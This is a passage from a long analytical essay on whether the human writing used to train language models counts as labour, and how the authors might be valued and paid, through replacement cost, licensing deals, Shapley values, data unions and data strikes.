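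The theory also has to stretch to cover everything in the training text, which includes jokes, love poems and quarrels about football. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), a lecture given in London, describes all knowledge as "a division of labour at large". If so, nothing a model could learn would count against the theory. Human text is also only the start of a model's training. Some of what the model later learns from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers need not copy anyone's way of working.

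### What models do to Virno's claim

Virno thought that much of the general intellect, or social knowledge, would stay in people because it consisted of mental abilities that "cannot be objectified in machinery". He counted speaking, remembering, learning, abstraction and self-reflection among these abilities.

Models can now hold a conversation, learn a new task from a few examples, summarise a long argument, write working software and solve mathematical problems that experts find hard. If Virno meant that no machine would be able to do these things, he was wrong.

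Virno distinguished the power to think from the works that thinking produces, such as a book or a formula. Developers train models on works, but with a large enough collection, a machine was able to acquire much of the ability that had produced them. Even Virno's example of the speaker no longer separates people from machines, since models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. A defender of Virno can still insist that only a living person really thinks, but that claim is no longer a guide to which abilities companies will be able to automate, and that was why it mattered for labour.

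*Large Language Models and General Intellect* argues that language models automate Marx's general intellect rather than the thinking skills of individuals. This fits how the models learn, since no single mechanic's knowledge accounts for a model's advice about cranks. It also suggests that Marx's emphasis on machinery holds up better today than Virno's correction.

A weaker form of Virno's idea may survive. In a 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli argues that AI will always depend on living people because it needs a continuing supply of fresh data. His main evidence is "model collapse". When researchers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones, the results become less varied and less accurate. Pasquinelli expects companies to prize human writing from before ChatGPT because it is uncontaminated by AI output.

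The evidence is weaker than he suggests. Collapse is most severe when each generation of models is trained mainly on the previous one's output. Developers can keep their human-written text and check what they add to it, and experiments that kept the original data largely avoided collapse. Companies also deliberately train models on machine-written text because it can be cleaner or more instructive than text from the web.

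Models still depend on people for knowledge that nobody has written down. When a manufacturer releases a new set of bicycle gears, a model can process the manual on the first day, but somebody has to ride through a wet winter to find out which part rusts.

### Conversations with chatbots

That cyclist may now tell a chatbot about the rust instead of a forum. Casilli mentions Amazon's use of live conversations to train Alexa, its voice assistant, as an earlier case of the same practice. The main chatbot companies had the following rules for personal accounts by the end of 2025, though they revise them often:

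| Chatbot | Did the company train on conversations? | What if the user refused? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user switched off a setting | OpenAI left new conversations out of training, but could still use one that the user had rated |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, if the user allowed it; the company asked existing users to choose, with the switch already set to "on" | Anthropic normally kept deleted conversations for 30 days, instead of keeping data for up to five years |
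| Gemini (Google) | Yes, while the user's activity setting was on | Google kept new conversations for up to 72 hours and did not train on them unless the user sent feedback |

Paying for a personal subscription did not by itself keep conversations out of training. Conversations on business accounts were generally excluded unless the customer chose otherwise. These rules give people more notice than the mechanic had in 2014, but the default settings raise the same doubt about consent as Medal's.

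Whether a user is working depends on what the user does. Someone who asks a chatbot how to remove a crank is just using the product. Someone who replies that the chatbot has named the wrong bolt usually wants a better answer, like a customer who tells a tailor that a sleeve is too long. The tailor may learn from the remark, but the customer is not working for the tailor.

Rating a chatbot's answer is much closer to labour for an AI company than writing an old forum post was, although it takes seconds and the user can ignore the request. Pressing the thumbs-down button mainly gives the company information about how the model performed, and normally does nothing for the conversation that prompted it. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers for the user to choose between, which is the same judgement that developers pay contract workers to make. The company designs the task, the product is still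 in development, and the user can see who is requesting the rating.

Corrections can also come close to labour when they are extensive and require expertise. Pasquinelli remarks that workers now have to pay for automating part of their own work. His remark fits a freelance translator with a personal subscription who spends all day correcting a chatbot's translations and has left the training setting on. The translator is working for clients, but the corrections also show the chatbot's developer how to do the job better. The remark fits an employee with a business account less well, since the developer would not normally train on those conversations.

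### The problem of dead authors

An old post has none of these features, so calling it labour for an AI company requires another argument. The usual one is that models depend on text that people put effort into writing, and that when a company's product depends on someone's effort, that effort is labour for the company.

The last premise is the weakest. Jane Austen, who died in 1817, put great effort into *Pride and Prejudice*, which is free to copy and almost certainly part of the training text of every large language model. The premise implies that she now works for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also implies that the builders of a Roman road work for any haulage company whose lorries still use the route.

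Austen also has all the features of an unwitting labourer. She did not know about the models, did not agree to the training, gets nothing for it and wrote the novel for another purpose. Li and colleagues' definition excludes her because she wrote on paper and produced no digital records. But it sets no limit on how much later such records may become useful, so it does not rule out a programmer who posted to a mailing list in 1995 and died in 2005.

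Counting only living contributors does not solve the problem. Suppose two mechanics posted equally good answers in 2014, and one died the year before a company trained its model on both answers. The mechanics had done the same thing, and the company used their answers in the same way. The survivor may have a better claim to compensation, because the survivor can still lose customers to the chatbot. That possible loss is a reason to care about what happens to people now, but it does not make only the survivor's answer labour for the company.

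A defender could instead accept that later use turns an activity into labour, but then nobody could know at the time whether they were working. A teenager's diary writing, for example, would count as labour only if a company digitised the diary fifty years later rather than the family throwing it away.

A better reply is that contributors worked for somebody else, who passed on the product. A person who picked cotton worked for the planter, even though the mill owner later spun it. Similarly, a journalist works for a newspaper that may sell its archive to an AI company, and the journalist's article is a product of labour. The reply also fits Reddit's licensing deals if posting on Reddit is labour for Reddit, which Fuchs and his critics disagree about. It doesn't fit a page that a crawler copied from somebody's personal website.

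People who post today can know that developers may use what they write, which makes it more reasonable to say that they have accepted this use, or at least the risk of it. It does not mean that an AI company has asked them to write anything.

The mechanic's answer was therefore a product of work, in Fuchs and Sevignani's sense of making something that meets a human need. But the mechanic wasn't working for the AI company. A contract worker who compares a model's answers is working for the company, and a user who rates them comes close to doing so. For most of the text in a training set, it makes more sense to ask what the company has taken than who has worked for it.

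### Stored labour, raw material, commons and colony

Marx called machines and materials dead labour, meaning the results of work already done. Pasquinelli applies this idea to AI when he writes of living knowledge becoming machine knowledge. The description fits both Austen and the mechanic, because their work can be useful long after they stopped doing it. It explains better than the alternatives how a model can depend on human effort without all those people being at work.

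But describing what went into the model does not settle whether anybody is owed money. Marx's mill owner paid for the cotton and used it up, whereas any number of developers can train on the mechanic's answer without using it up.

People in business often compare data to oil. The comparison draws attention to what developers contribute, since they have to process web pages to make a chatbot, much as refiners process crude oil to make petrol. It also explains why one page is worth so little until someone combines it with millions of others. Marx used "raw material" to mean something that labour has already altered, such as ore that miners have dug up, so calling data a raw material is compatible with the idea that it is stored labour.

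The comparison with oil explains the complaints of identifiable authors less well, because authors, unlike oil fields, have a style and a reputation to lose. In 2022 Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, found that people were typing his name into image generators to get pictures in his style. He worried that the imitations would crowd out his own work in online searches.

A third description is that AI companies take from a commons, a resource that many people share and maintain. Pasquinelli argues that the companies gather collective knowledge into their models and collect rent on it. This description best accounts for the fact that each contribution is dispensable. If the knowledge is valuable mainly as a whole, looking for the mechanic's exact share is a mistake.

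Copying text does not use it up the way overgrazing uses up a common pasture, so the danger to the commons is indirect. If cyclists take their questions to chatbots, the forum will have fewer new answers for anyone to read. Sites may also shut out the public to keep out crawlers, as Reddit considered doing. Describing training text as a commons has a weakness, because much of it was never common property. A novelist who sells copies of her book has not made it common property, and calling it part of a commons could make it harder for her to object to its use.

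Nick Couldry, a British sociologist, and Ulises Mejias, a Mexican-born communication scholar, compare the collection of data with colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that companies treat data about people's lives as free to take, as European empires treated land and resources. They also compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it. Their main objection is to the taking itself, whether or not the data is a product of labour.

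This description best explains why it matters who takes from whom. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud so it could build speech recognition for their language. Volunteers recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Outside companies wanted access to the recordings, but the broadcaster refused. The British Empire had taken the speakers' land, and schools had punished their grandparents for using the language, so they had particular reasons not to let foreign companies profit from it. Less speech was available in Māori than in English, which also put them in a stronger position to refuse, as Li and colleagues' question about replaceability would suggest.

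The comparison is much less convincing for a well-paid programmer in California whose code helped to train Copilot. The programmer still has the code, whereas colonised people lost their land and often their lives. The comparison also does not always replace the idea of labour. The Māori volunteers read sentences chosen for them in order to train a machine, so they were working by almost any test. The broadcaster, however, wanted Māori to decide what happened to the recordings, rather than wages for the volunteers.

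## What the unpaid contributions are worth

Even if writing an old forum post was not labour for an AI company, the company might still owe the author something. A claim for payment needs an amount, but the available estimates differ widely because they measure different things. Some researchers estimate the cost of having the material written again. Others look at what companies have paid for it, or at how much worse a model would be without it. For the bicycle mechanic's 200-word answer, these methods give about 43 cents, about one cent and practically nothing, respectively.

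### The cost of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the replacement cost of the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, meaning what a developer would have to pay people to write it from scratch. They compared this with the cost of training each model, taken from earlier research that added up the price of chips, electricity and, for some models, staff.

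The estimate uses deliberately low assumptions. It assumes that everyone writes 30 words a minute, which is slow typing but leaves no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a 70,000-word novel takes about 39 hours and costs $150. The mechanic's answer takes less than seven minutes and costs 43 cents, although the mechanic actually spent twenty minutes on it.

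Even so, the text cost more than the training for every model they studied, generally 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024.

DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, the sum looks like this:

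14.8 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.1 trillion words

11.1 trillion words ÷ 1,800 words an hour = about 6.2 billion hours

6.2 billion hours × $3.85 = about $24 billion

That is about a tenth of the hours Fuchs counted for Facebook's users in 2011. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so the text would have cost more than 4,000 times as much. Counting each token as a whole word gives a ratio close to Kandpal and Raffel's 6,000. The ratio would be smaller if DeepSeek's figure included staff and earlier experiments, but the text would still have cost far more than the training.

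Kandpal and Raffel checked their rates against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. By their method, its 40 million words would cost $85,560 to write. The fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word. At that price, DeepSeek's training text would cost almost $9 trillion.

Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the revenue of ten organisations that had trained large models. The cost was more than a tenth of a year's revenue for eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue for three. The comparison overstates the burden somewhat, since a company can use the same text for several models. They conclude that paying the people who wrote the text should be the largest expense in making a model.

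The main problem with this conclusion is that no buyer would commission most of the text. The web contains thousands of explanations of how to mend a puncture and a great many arguments about football. A developer that had to pay for every word would order far fewer and choose them more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel themselves cite research finding that developers could repeat the same text up to four times during training with little loss of quality. On that evidence alone, a developer might need to buy only a quarter as many words.

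Their calculation also doesn't match their definition of replacement cost. They define it as the cost of an equally useful set of texts, but they calculate the cost of an equally long one. People typing without pause for $3.85 an hour would not produce textbooks or working software. The estimate is therefore too low for the best material and too high for the worst, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

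The amount of work that goes into something also doesn't show what it is worth. Someone who spends a year building a model cathedral out of matchsticks can't expect a year's wages for it unless somebody wants it. Even Marx, who based value on labour time, thought that labour spent on a useless thing created no value.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss a different objection, that people also learn from what others publish. Suppose a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to speed up their company's products and gets a raise. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise. The comparison works less well for an AI developer that copies trillions of words and sells a product that can take customers away from the people who wrote them. If that competition is the grievance, compensation should depend on what the writers lose rather than on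 how long they spent typing.

Replacement cost is more useful where a developer would otherwise have to hire someone. For instance, developers already pay contract workers to write example answers and compare outputs, so that work has an actual price.

### Moderators' hours

Moderation suits this method better, because platforms such as Facebook and YouTube pay people to do it. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) estimated what Reddit would have had to pay for its volunteers' moderation in 2020.

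Reddit keeps a private log of moderators' actions on each board, such as approving a comment or banning a user. The researchers obtained the logs of 126 boards, some of which had made them public, and removed the actions of automated accounts. That left more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people. The logs record when a moderator finished an action but not when they started it. If two actions came within a minute of each other, the researchers counted the gap as time spent on the second. For an isolated action, they used the time that moderator typically spent on the same kind of action.

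They then used publicly visible activity to extend the results to about 21,500 active moderators across Reddit, and arrived at 466 hours a day. For a wage, they looked at what content moderators charged on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where the median in the United States was $20 an hour:

466 hours × 365 days × $20 = about $3.4 million a year

This was 2.8 per cent of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The total depends heavily on the wage used. It falls to $1 million at the median rate for freelancers in the Philippines, where many large platforms hire moderators, and rises to $4.4 million at the American average of $26 an hour. A second method of extending the sample gave a range of 359 to 611 hours a day.

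If $3.4 million were shared equally, each active moderator would get about $158 a year. But the busiest tenth of the moderators in the sample did 68 per cent of the work, and some of them spent 40 minutes a day on it, which is worth almost $4,900 a year at $20 an hour.

Li and colleagues present their figure as a minimum. The logs leave out answering messages from users, discussing difficult cases with other moderators and writing software to catch spam. The estimate is also out of date, because Reddit is a much bigger business than it was in 2020, yet *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements between Reddit moderators, still cites the $3.4 million.

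The figure may also be low because a hired moderator who knew nothing about bicycles might miss dangerous advice about brakes, so Reddit could need more paid hours than the volunteers put in. Replacement cost also leaves out the advertising income that Reddit would lose without moderation, which could be far more than $3.4 million. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much advertising revenue depends on moderators. Replacement cost therefore probably understates what moderation is worth to the company, although it overstates the worth of most training text.

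### What companies have paid

Some AI developers now pay for training material. The best-known payments have gone mainly to companies, although book authors have received a share:

| Payment | Known terms | Who receives the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's licences, by early 2024 | At least $203 million over two to three years | Reddit |
| Stack Overflow's licences | Price not public | Stack Overflow |
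| OpenAI's licence with News Corp, 2024 | An estimated $250 million over five years | News Corp |
| HarperCollins's licence for some non-fiction books, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | Author and publisher, half each |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025 | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees | Authors and publishers |

Reddit disclosed the $203 million before it went public in 2024. 404 Media reported that Google accounted for $60 million a year. At the end of 2023, Reddit had more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments:

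$203 million ÷ 17 billion = about 1.2 cents per post or comment

If Reddit had passed on all the licensing money and divided it equally among contributions, a mechanic with 500 answers on the site would have received about $6. This would pay as much for a one-word joke as for a careful explanation of how to remove a crank, so a fairer division might pay the mechanic more. But the licences also cover newer posts, which lowers the price per item.

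The price may not hold. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected its existing long-term contracts, which were mostly for content, to bring in $118.9 million in 2026 but only $24.8 million in 2027, so it will need to renew them or find new customers. On 31 July 2026, its shares fell 21 per cent after it announced quarterly results without any new licence, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Reddit said that talks were continuing. In return for the posts, it also wanted chatbots to name it as a source and send readers to its site.

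Rijo reported that Reddit's revenue from sources other than advertising rose 35 per cent in a year, to $48 million between July and September 2026. Even if all of it came from licences and was shared equally among daily users, each would receive only about 37 cents for the quarter. Regular contributors could receive more, since most daily users probably write little.

Stack Overflow licenses its programming questions and answers to OpenAI and others. The income from this must be well below its total revenue of about $115 million a year, because the company now earns most of its money from products for businesses, according to Oh's *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI*. One of these products uses the same archive to answer employees' questions. Although the archive is evidently useful for training models, Stack Overflow has been a poor investment. The technology investor Prosus bought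 it for about $1.8 billion in 2021 and has since written off 68 per cent of the price, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*.

The estimate for News Corp comes from *Large Language Models as Search Engines* by Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025). They point out that such deals are practical only for large owners of content. A developer can negotiate with one newspaper group, but not with every blogger. News Corp has already paid its staff journalists a salary for their articles and normally owns the copyright, whereas forum posters have received no salary or fee for their posts.

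### Why the platform collects the money

Posters on Reddit keep the copyright in what they write, but Reddit can sell it because they grant the company a licence when they open an account and accept the user agreement. The licence is "royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable", in the wording quoted by Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts.

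In Reddit's user agreement, "royalty-free" means that Reddit owes the poster nothing, however much it earns from the post. "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" mean that the permission to use the post has no end date and the poster can't withdraw it. "Sublicensable" lets Reddit give the same permission to Google or OpenAI. The agreement now mentions training AI models.

Because the licence is "non-exclusive", the mechanic could in theory sell the same answer to Google directly, but Google would have no reason to buy it when it can get it from Reddit along with billions of others. Kandpal and Raffel also note that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them or where to send payment. Even a one-cent payment would cost more than a cent to process.

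Stack Overflow's contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse their answers, even commercially, if they credit the author and share adapted versions on the same terms. So Stack Overflow is selling convenient access to the archive more than the right to read it. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reports that some contributors objected when the company announced the deal, saying they had never agreed to this use.

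Platforms also go to court to protect this income. Reddit is suing the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that collect web data, accusing them of getting round its security measures (Perlman, 2026, *Reddit Defends Data-Scraping Claims Against Perplexity*). Reddit's user agreement does not entitle the people who wrote the posts to a share of anything the company wins.

### What copyright settlements pay for

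Book authors have done better than forum posters, partly because their contracts usually give them a share of licensing income. Under the HarperCollins deal, authors who chose to take part received $2,500 per book.

The Anthropic settlement is much larger, but it was for how the company obtained books, not for training on them. Authors had sued the company for using their books without permission. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, explain that Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he also found that Anthropic had infringed copyright when it first downloaded the books. The plaintiffs had shown that it took millions of them from pirate libraries.

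Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than face a trial over the downloads. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the payment equally unless they agree otherwise.

A company that bought and scanned the same books would have owed nothing further under Alsup's ruling, so the $3,000 mainly reflects the risk of losing in court. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, whatever the owner has lost. The settlement covers only books whose copyright had been registered in time, which leaves out nearly everything people write online.

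Another judge, Vince Chhabria, also ruled for a developer, Meta, but he thought that training on protected books would generally be illegal and that the authors had argued their case badly. Cooper and colleagues counted dozens of American lawsuits still undecided in late 2025. Some others have ended in private settlements. Universal Music, for example, settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025 without disclosing the amount.

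This uncertainty affects the price of every licence. If developers may train on public text for free, they will pay a platform only for reliable access, fresh posts and protection from lawsuits. If courts require permission, the same posts will cost more, although they will be no more useful to a model.

### What one person adds

The most direct way to measure how much the mechanic's answer contributes to a model would be to train the model twice, with and without the answer, and compare the results. The difference is the answer's marginal contribution. But training is partly random, so even two models trained on the same text can differ slightly, and this random variation would probably hide any effect of a single answer.

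The test has a more basic problem, which appears even with three people. Suppose Ana and Ben, both mechanics, have each written an equally good guide to brakes, and Chloe has written a guide to gears. A developer can train a chatbot on any combination of their guides, and its daily income depends on which ones it includes:

| Guides included | Income |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| Ana's, Ben's or both | $60 |
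| Chloe's only | $30 |
| Chloe's with Ana's, Ben's or both | $120 |

Ben's guide adds nothing to Ana's because they cover the same subject. The gear guide is worth more alongside a brake guide, since many cyclists want help with both.

With all three guides, the chatbot earns $120. Removing either Ana's or Ben's guide makes no difference because the other is still there, but removing Chloe's reduces earnings by $60. If the developer paid each person their marginal contribution, Ana and Ben would get nothing, even though the chatbot would earn only $30 without their two guides. Chloe would get $60, so the payments would account for only half of the income.

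In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this problem. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with the income they add on arrival. Since the result depends on who comes first, work it out for every possible order and take the average:

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $60 | $0 | $60 |
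| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $90 | $0 | $30 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$35** | **$35** | **$50** |

In general, for a person *i* in a group of *n* people:

Shapley value of *i* = average over all *n*! orders of [v(P and *i*) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of people who arrived before *i*, v is the income a set of people can produce, and *n*! is the number of possible orders, which is 6 for three people.

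The shares now add up to $120. Ana and Ben get the same amount because their guides are interchangeable, and someone who added nothing in any order would get nothing. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that has these properties and also gives each person the sum of their separate shares when two businesses are combined.

Suppose 1,000 mechanics, rather than two, have written equally good guides to brakes. Only the first mechanic to arrive adds anything, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being first. Each mechanic's Shapley value falls to about 6 cents, while Chloe's rises to almost $60. The chatbot would lose nothing if any one guide disappeared, but it would lose $90 a day if all of them did.

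Most contributors to a language model are in the same position as these mechanics, but someone who wrote the only good description of an obscure gear hub has a stronger claim.

### Can a developer calculate these shares?

Calculating exact Shapley values for a real model is impossible. The developer would have to train a separate model on the texts of each possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, but twenty form more than a million. Researchers have devised shortcuts, such as estimating from a finished model how much a passage affected a particular answer. Kandpal and Raffel report that many of these methods are still impractical for large language models. They add that methods that need less computation, which look for training text similar to the model's output, are probably not reliable enough for deciding what people should earn.

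Even with better computing, someone would still have to choose what v measures. Love poems will be worth very little if v is a score on a programming test, but they may be worth more if it is the number of subscribers.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a contributor. In the example, the three writers divide the whole $120 and the developer who built the chatbot gets nothing. If the developer is counted as a fourth contributor, and the guides would earn nothing without it, its share is $67.50 and the writers divide the other $52.50. Adding the company that made the chips would reduce the writers' share again. The Shapley value can divide credit among the contributors included in the calculation, but it can't be used to decide whom to include, which is a question of fairness.

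### Why the estimates disagree

Each method values the text in a different situation. Replacement cost is what the developer would pay for every word again if all the text were gone. The marginal contribution of one answer is what that answer adds when the developer still has everything else. A licence price comes from an actual negotiation, in which the developer may be able to get the same text elsewhere and the law is unclear.

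The ranking of the estimates therefore changes when they cover everyone's writing together. For a single answer, replacement cost gives the highest figure and marginal contribution the lowest. But if all human writing disappeared from the training data, a developer would have no chatbot to sell, so the marginal contribution of all that writing could be as large as the developer's whole business. Both results are correct. It is a mistake to argue from the tiny value of one answer that all of them together are worth little. It is also a mistake to divide the value of the whole by the number of writers and expect a developer to offer each of them that amount.

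Licence prices are the best evidence of what developers will pay under present conditions, but a poor measure of what contributors deserve, because they depend so much on who is selling. Reddit has far more bargaining power than the mechanic because it can withhold 17 billion posts and comments at once instead of just one.

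## Payment, collective bargaining and common ownership

Contributors would have some of Reddit's bargaining power if they could sell or withhold their posts together. Such collective bargaining is part of data as labour, a proposal that companies pay people for the data they produce. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suggested such payments in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), and the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). *Wages for Facebook* had demanded a wage mainly to make people see posting as work, whereas Lanier, Posner and Weyl wanted companies to pay.

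### Data as labour

A mining company that is the only employer in a town can keep wages low because the miners have nowhere else to work. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer, or very few, a monopsony. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff, Lanier, Weyl and colleagues, 2018) argues that a few technology companies have this kind of power over the people who supply their data.

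An example shows how such a company might hold the price at zero. Suppose a mapping company gets 100 photographs of shopfronts a day for nothing, and each is worth 10 cents to it. If it offered 5 cents a photograph, people would send 150:

value of the extra photographs = 50 × 10 cents = $5.00

cost of paying for all of them = 150 × 5 cents = $7.50

The company does better by paying nothing, although people would have supplied another 50 photographs for less than their value. Unpaid contributors also have less reason to take good photographs. If several mapping companies competed for the photographs, one could attract contributors by paying, and the price would rise.

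In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary for general readers, Lanier and Weyl expect competition alone to be too weak, because the largest platforms attract users by already having so many. They therefore propose data unions to negotiate prices, organise strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data. They also suggest a minimum data wage but leave open how it would work for activities people enjoy. Both then worked at Microsoft, which competed with the advertising companies they criticised.

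The photograph example depends on the company paying everyone the same. In practice, companies often pay only for data they can't get free. General Intuition pays some players to record their games on Nerve but uses other players' Medal clips without paying for them. Selective payment gets the company its extra data, so the market may waste less than Lanier and Weyl suggest, but the other players remain unpaid.

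Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give a different reason for the low price. Copying information costs almost nothing, and competition pushes prices towards the cost of one more copy. On this account, breaking up the largest technology companies wouldn't help the bicycle mechanic, because ten small AI companies could copy the forum answer as easily as one big one. This explains the price of published text better than monopsony does, but monopsony better explains the price of data a company can't easily copy, such as the live locations of a traffic app's users.

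Vincent and his co-authors want trusted organisations to bargain for large groups of people. These organisations could negotiate over payment, what companies may use the information for, and what those companies must report. One obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids independent sellers from agreeing on prices, so the authors ask governments to state clearly which joint bargaining is legal.

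### Objections to paying individuals

Judging by Reddit's licensing income, most individual payments would be tiny. Posner and Weyl thought payments might eventually reach $20,000 a year for a family of four if AI became a large part of the economy. But growth in AI would not by itself make another guide to bicycle brakes more valuable to a developer that already had a thousand. Contributors would have to bargain for a larger share.

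Working out how much each contributor deserves is also difficult, because nobody can calculate Shapley shares for millions of people. The stock photo company Shutterstock instead shares licensing revenue largely according to how many pictures each person contributed. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that this kind of rule can reward people for flooding a site with machine-made pictures.

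The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected in 2020 that paying for personal data would turn privacy into something poorer people had to sell. Someone struggling with the rent has more reason than a rich person to sell a record of their movements, and a higher minimum price would make the sale more tempting. Personal data also often reveals something about other people, and the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues have shown that this can lower its price. People whose friends have already sold data revealing a good deal about them have less privacy left to protect, so they may sell their own data for less. These objections matter less for the mechanic's answer, which was public from the start.

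Payment may also discourage people who give freely. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli pupils from door to door to collect for charity. Pupils whom the researchers paid 1 per cent of what they raised collected less than unpaid pupils. Those paid 10 per cent collected more than those paid 1 per cent, but no more than the unpaid pupils. Studies of blood donation, however, have usually found that rewards such as gift cards bring in more donors. Payment is probably most likely to discourage people when it is very small, and most forums could afford only very small payments.

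### A model of compulsory payment

Some lawmakers want to make payment compulsory. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how a platform might respond.

Their imaginary platform sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, and pictures from an AI model it has trained on both creators' work. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between the two creators' styles, and customers value a picture less the further it is from their taste. The AI can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for the AI's. Staying on the platform costs the creators something, and a creator who leaves takes the training data away.

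If the platform does not pay creators for using their pictures to train its AI, they earn money only from selling those pictures. The platform then has to keep the price low enough for the weaker creator to sell some and stay. If the platform has to share its AI revenue with the creators, they will stay even if nobody buys their pictures. It can then raise the price of the pictures, which pushes customers towards the AI.

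The following results come from putting one of the paper's own sets of numbers into its formulas. The creators receive 30 per cent of revenue from their own pictures in both cases, and they also share 30 per cent of AI revenue if payment is compulsory:

| | No payment for training | Compulsory payment |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
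| Customers who choose the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Customers who choose the better creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers who choose the weaker creator | 5% | None |
| Better creator's income per 100 customers | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Weaker creator's income per 100 customers | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| Platform's profit per 100 customers | 42.9 | 38.9 |

Under compulsory payment, the AI takes most of the creators' remaining customers, even though it is no better or cheaper. Both creators still earn more than they did without it. The platform loses some profit, and customers are worse off because pictures they used to buy cheaply now cost more. A photographer who mainly wants an income would welcome the rule, but one who wants people to choose their pictures might not.

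The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, a platform with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect anyone's sales, whether or not it pays. Reddit's licence gives it such rights. The model also has only two creators, and the AI needs both. If one photographer left a site with many thousands, the AI would hardly get worse, so the site would have little reason to keep prices low for that photographer's sake. In an extension of the model, creators keep more of their customers if people find it hard to get the picture they want from the AI. Luo and colleagues leave open whether creators would keep producing new pictures, and they have no data on whether the possible side effect of a payment rule that they identify actually occurs.

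### A bonus for new work

Chaimanowong studies a different payment, which a platform funds itself to get more new work from people. In this model, each creator can make something by hand, at a cost, or generate it with AI for free, and the platform can't tell which they did. The AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others, and items of the same kind compete for the same people's attention.

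The platform offers a fixed bonus for every item that earns more than a certain amount. AI output tends to resemble material that is already plentiful, so it often earns too little to qualify. Someone with unusual taste can qualify by making things AI rarely produces. Because the earnings threshold excludes much of the AI output, the platform doesn't need software to detect it.

In one simulation, AI produced nearly all the content when there was no bonus. A bonus raised the platform's revenue by 10 per cent and its profit, after paying the bonus, by 3 per cent. When the platform made the bonus slightly easier to qualify for, revenue rose further but the gain in profit shrank to 1 per cent.

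Chaimanowong then ran the simulation for ten rounds, training each new AI model on the previous round's content. Most customers had one of two quite different tastes. Without a bonus, the content drifted midway between the two, which suited almost nobody. The best bonus raised the platform's total profit by 8 per cent.

These gains may be hard to reproduce. The simulation assumes that the platform keeps 90 per cent of revenue, although Chaimanowong gives 30 to 45 per cent as typical. Each AI model trains only on the previous round's content, which is close to the conditions that make model collapse most severe. The simulation also assumes that creators cannot steer the AI towards neglected tastes without effort, which becomes less realistic as AI gets better at following instructions. In another of Chaimanowong's examples, the platform did best by paying no bonus once the AI matched customers'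 tastes fairly well.

The bonus and the compulsory payment give creators opposite incentives. The payment, a share of AI revenue, lets them stay on a platform without selling anything, while the bonus goes only to work that finds an audience. But because the bonus rewards current sales, the mechanic would get nothing from it for a 2014 answer that helped train a model.

### Data strikes

Contributors who want better terms could threaten to withhold their data. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) tested how much this would hurt a company by simulating strikes and boycotts on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the site, while boycotters left it. The researchers counted how many of the films users liked appeared in their recommendations.

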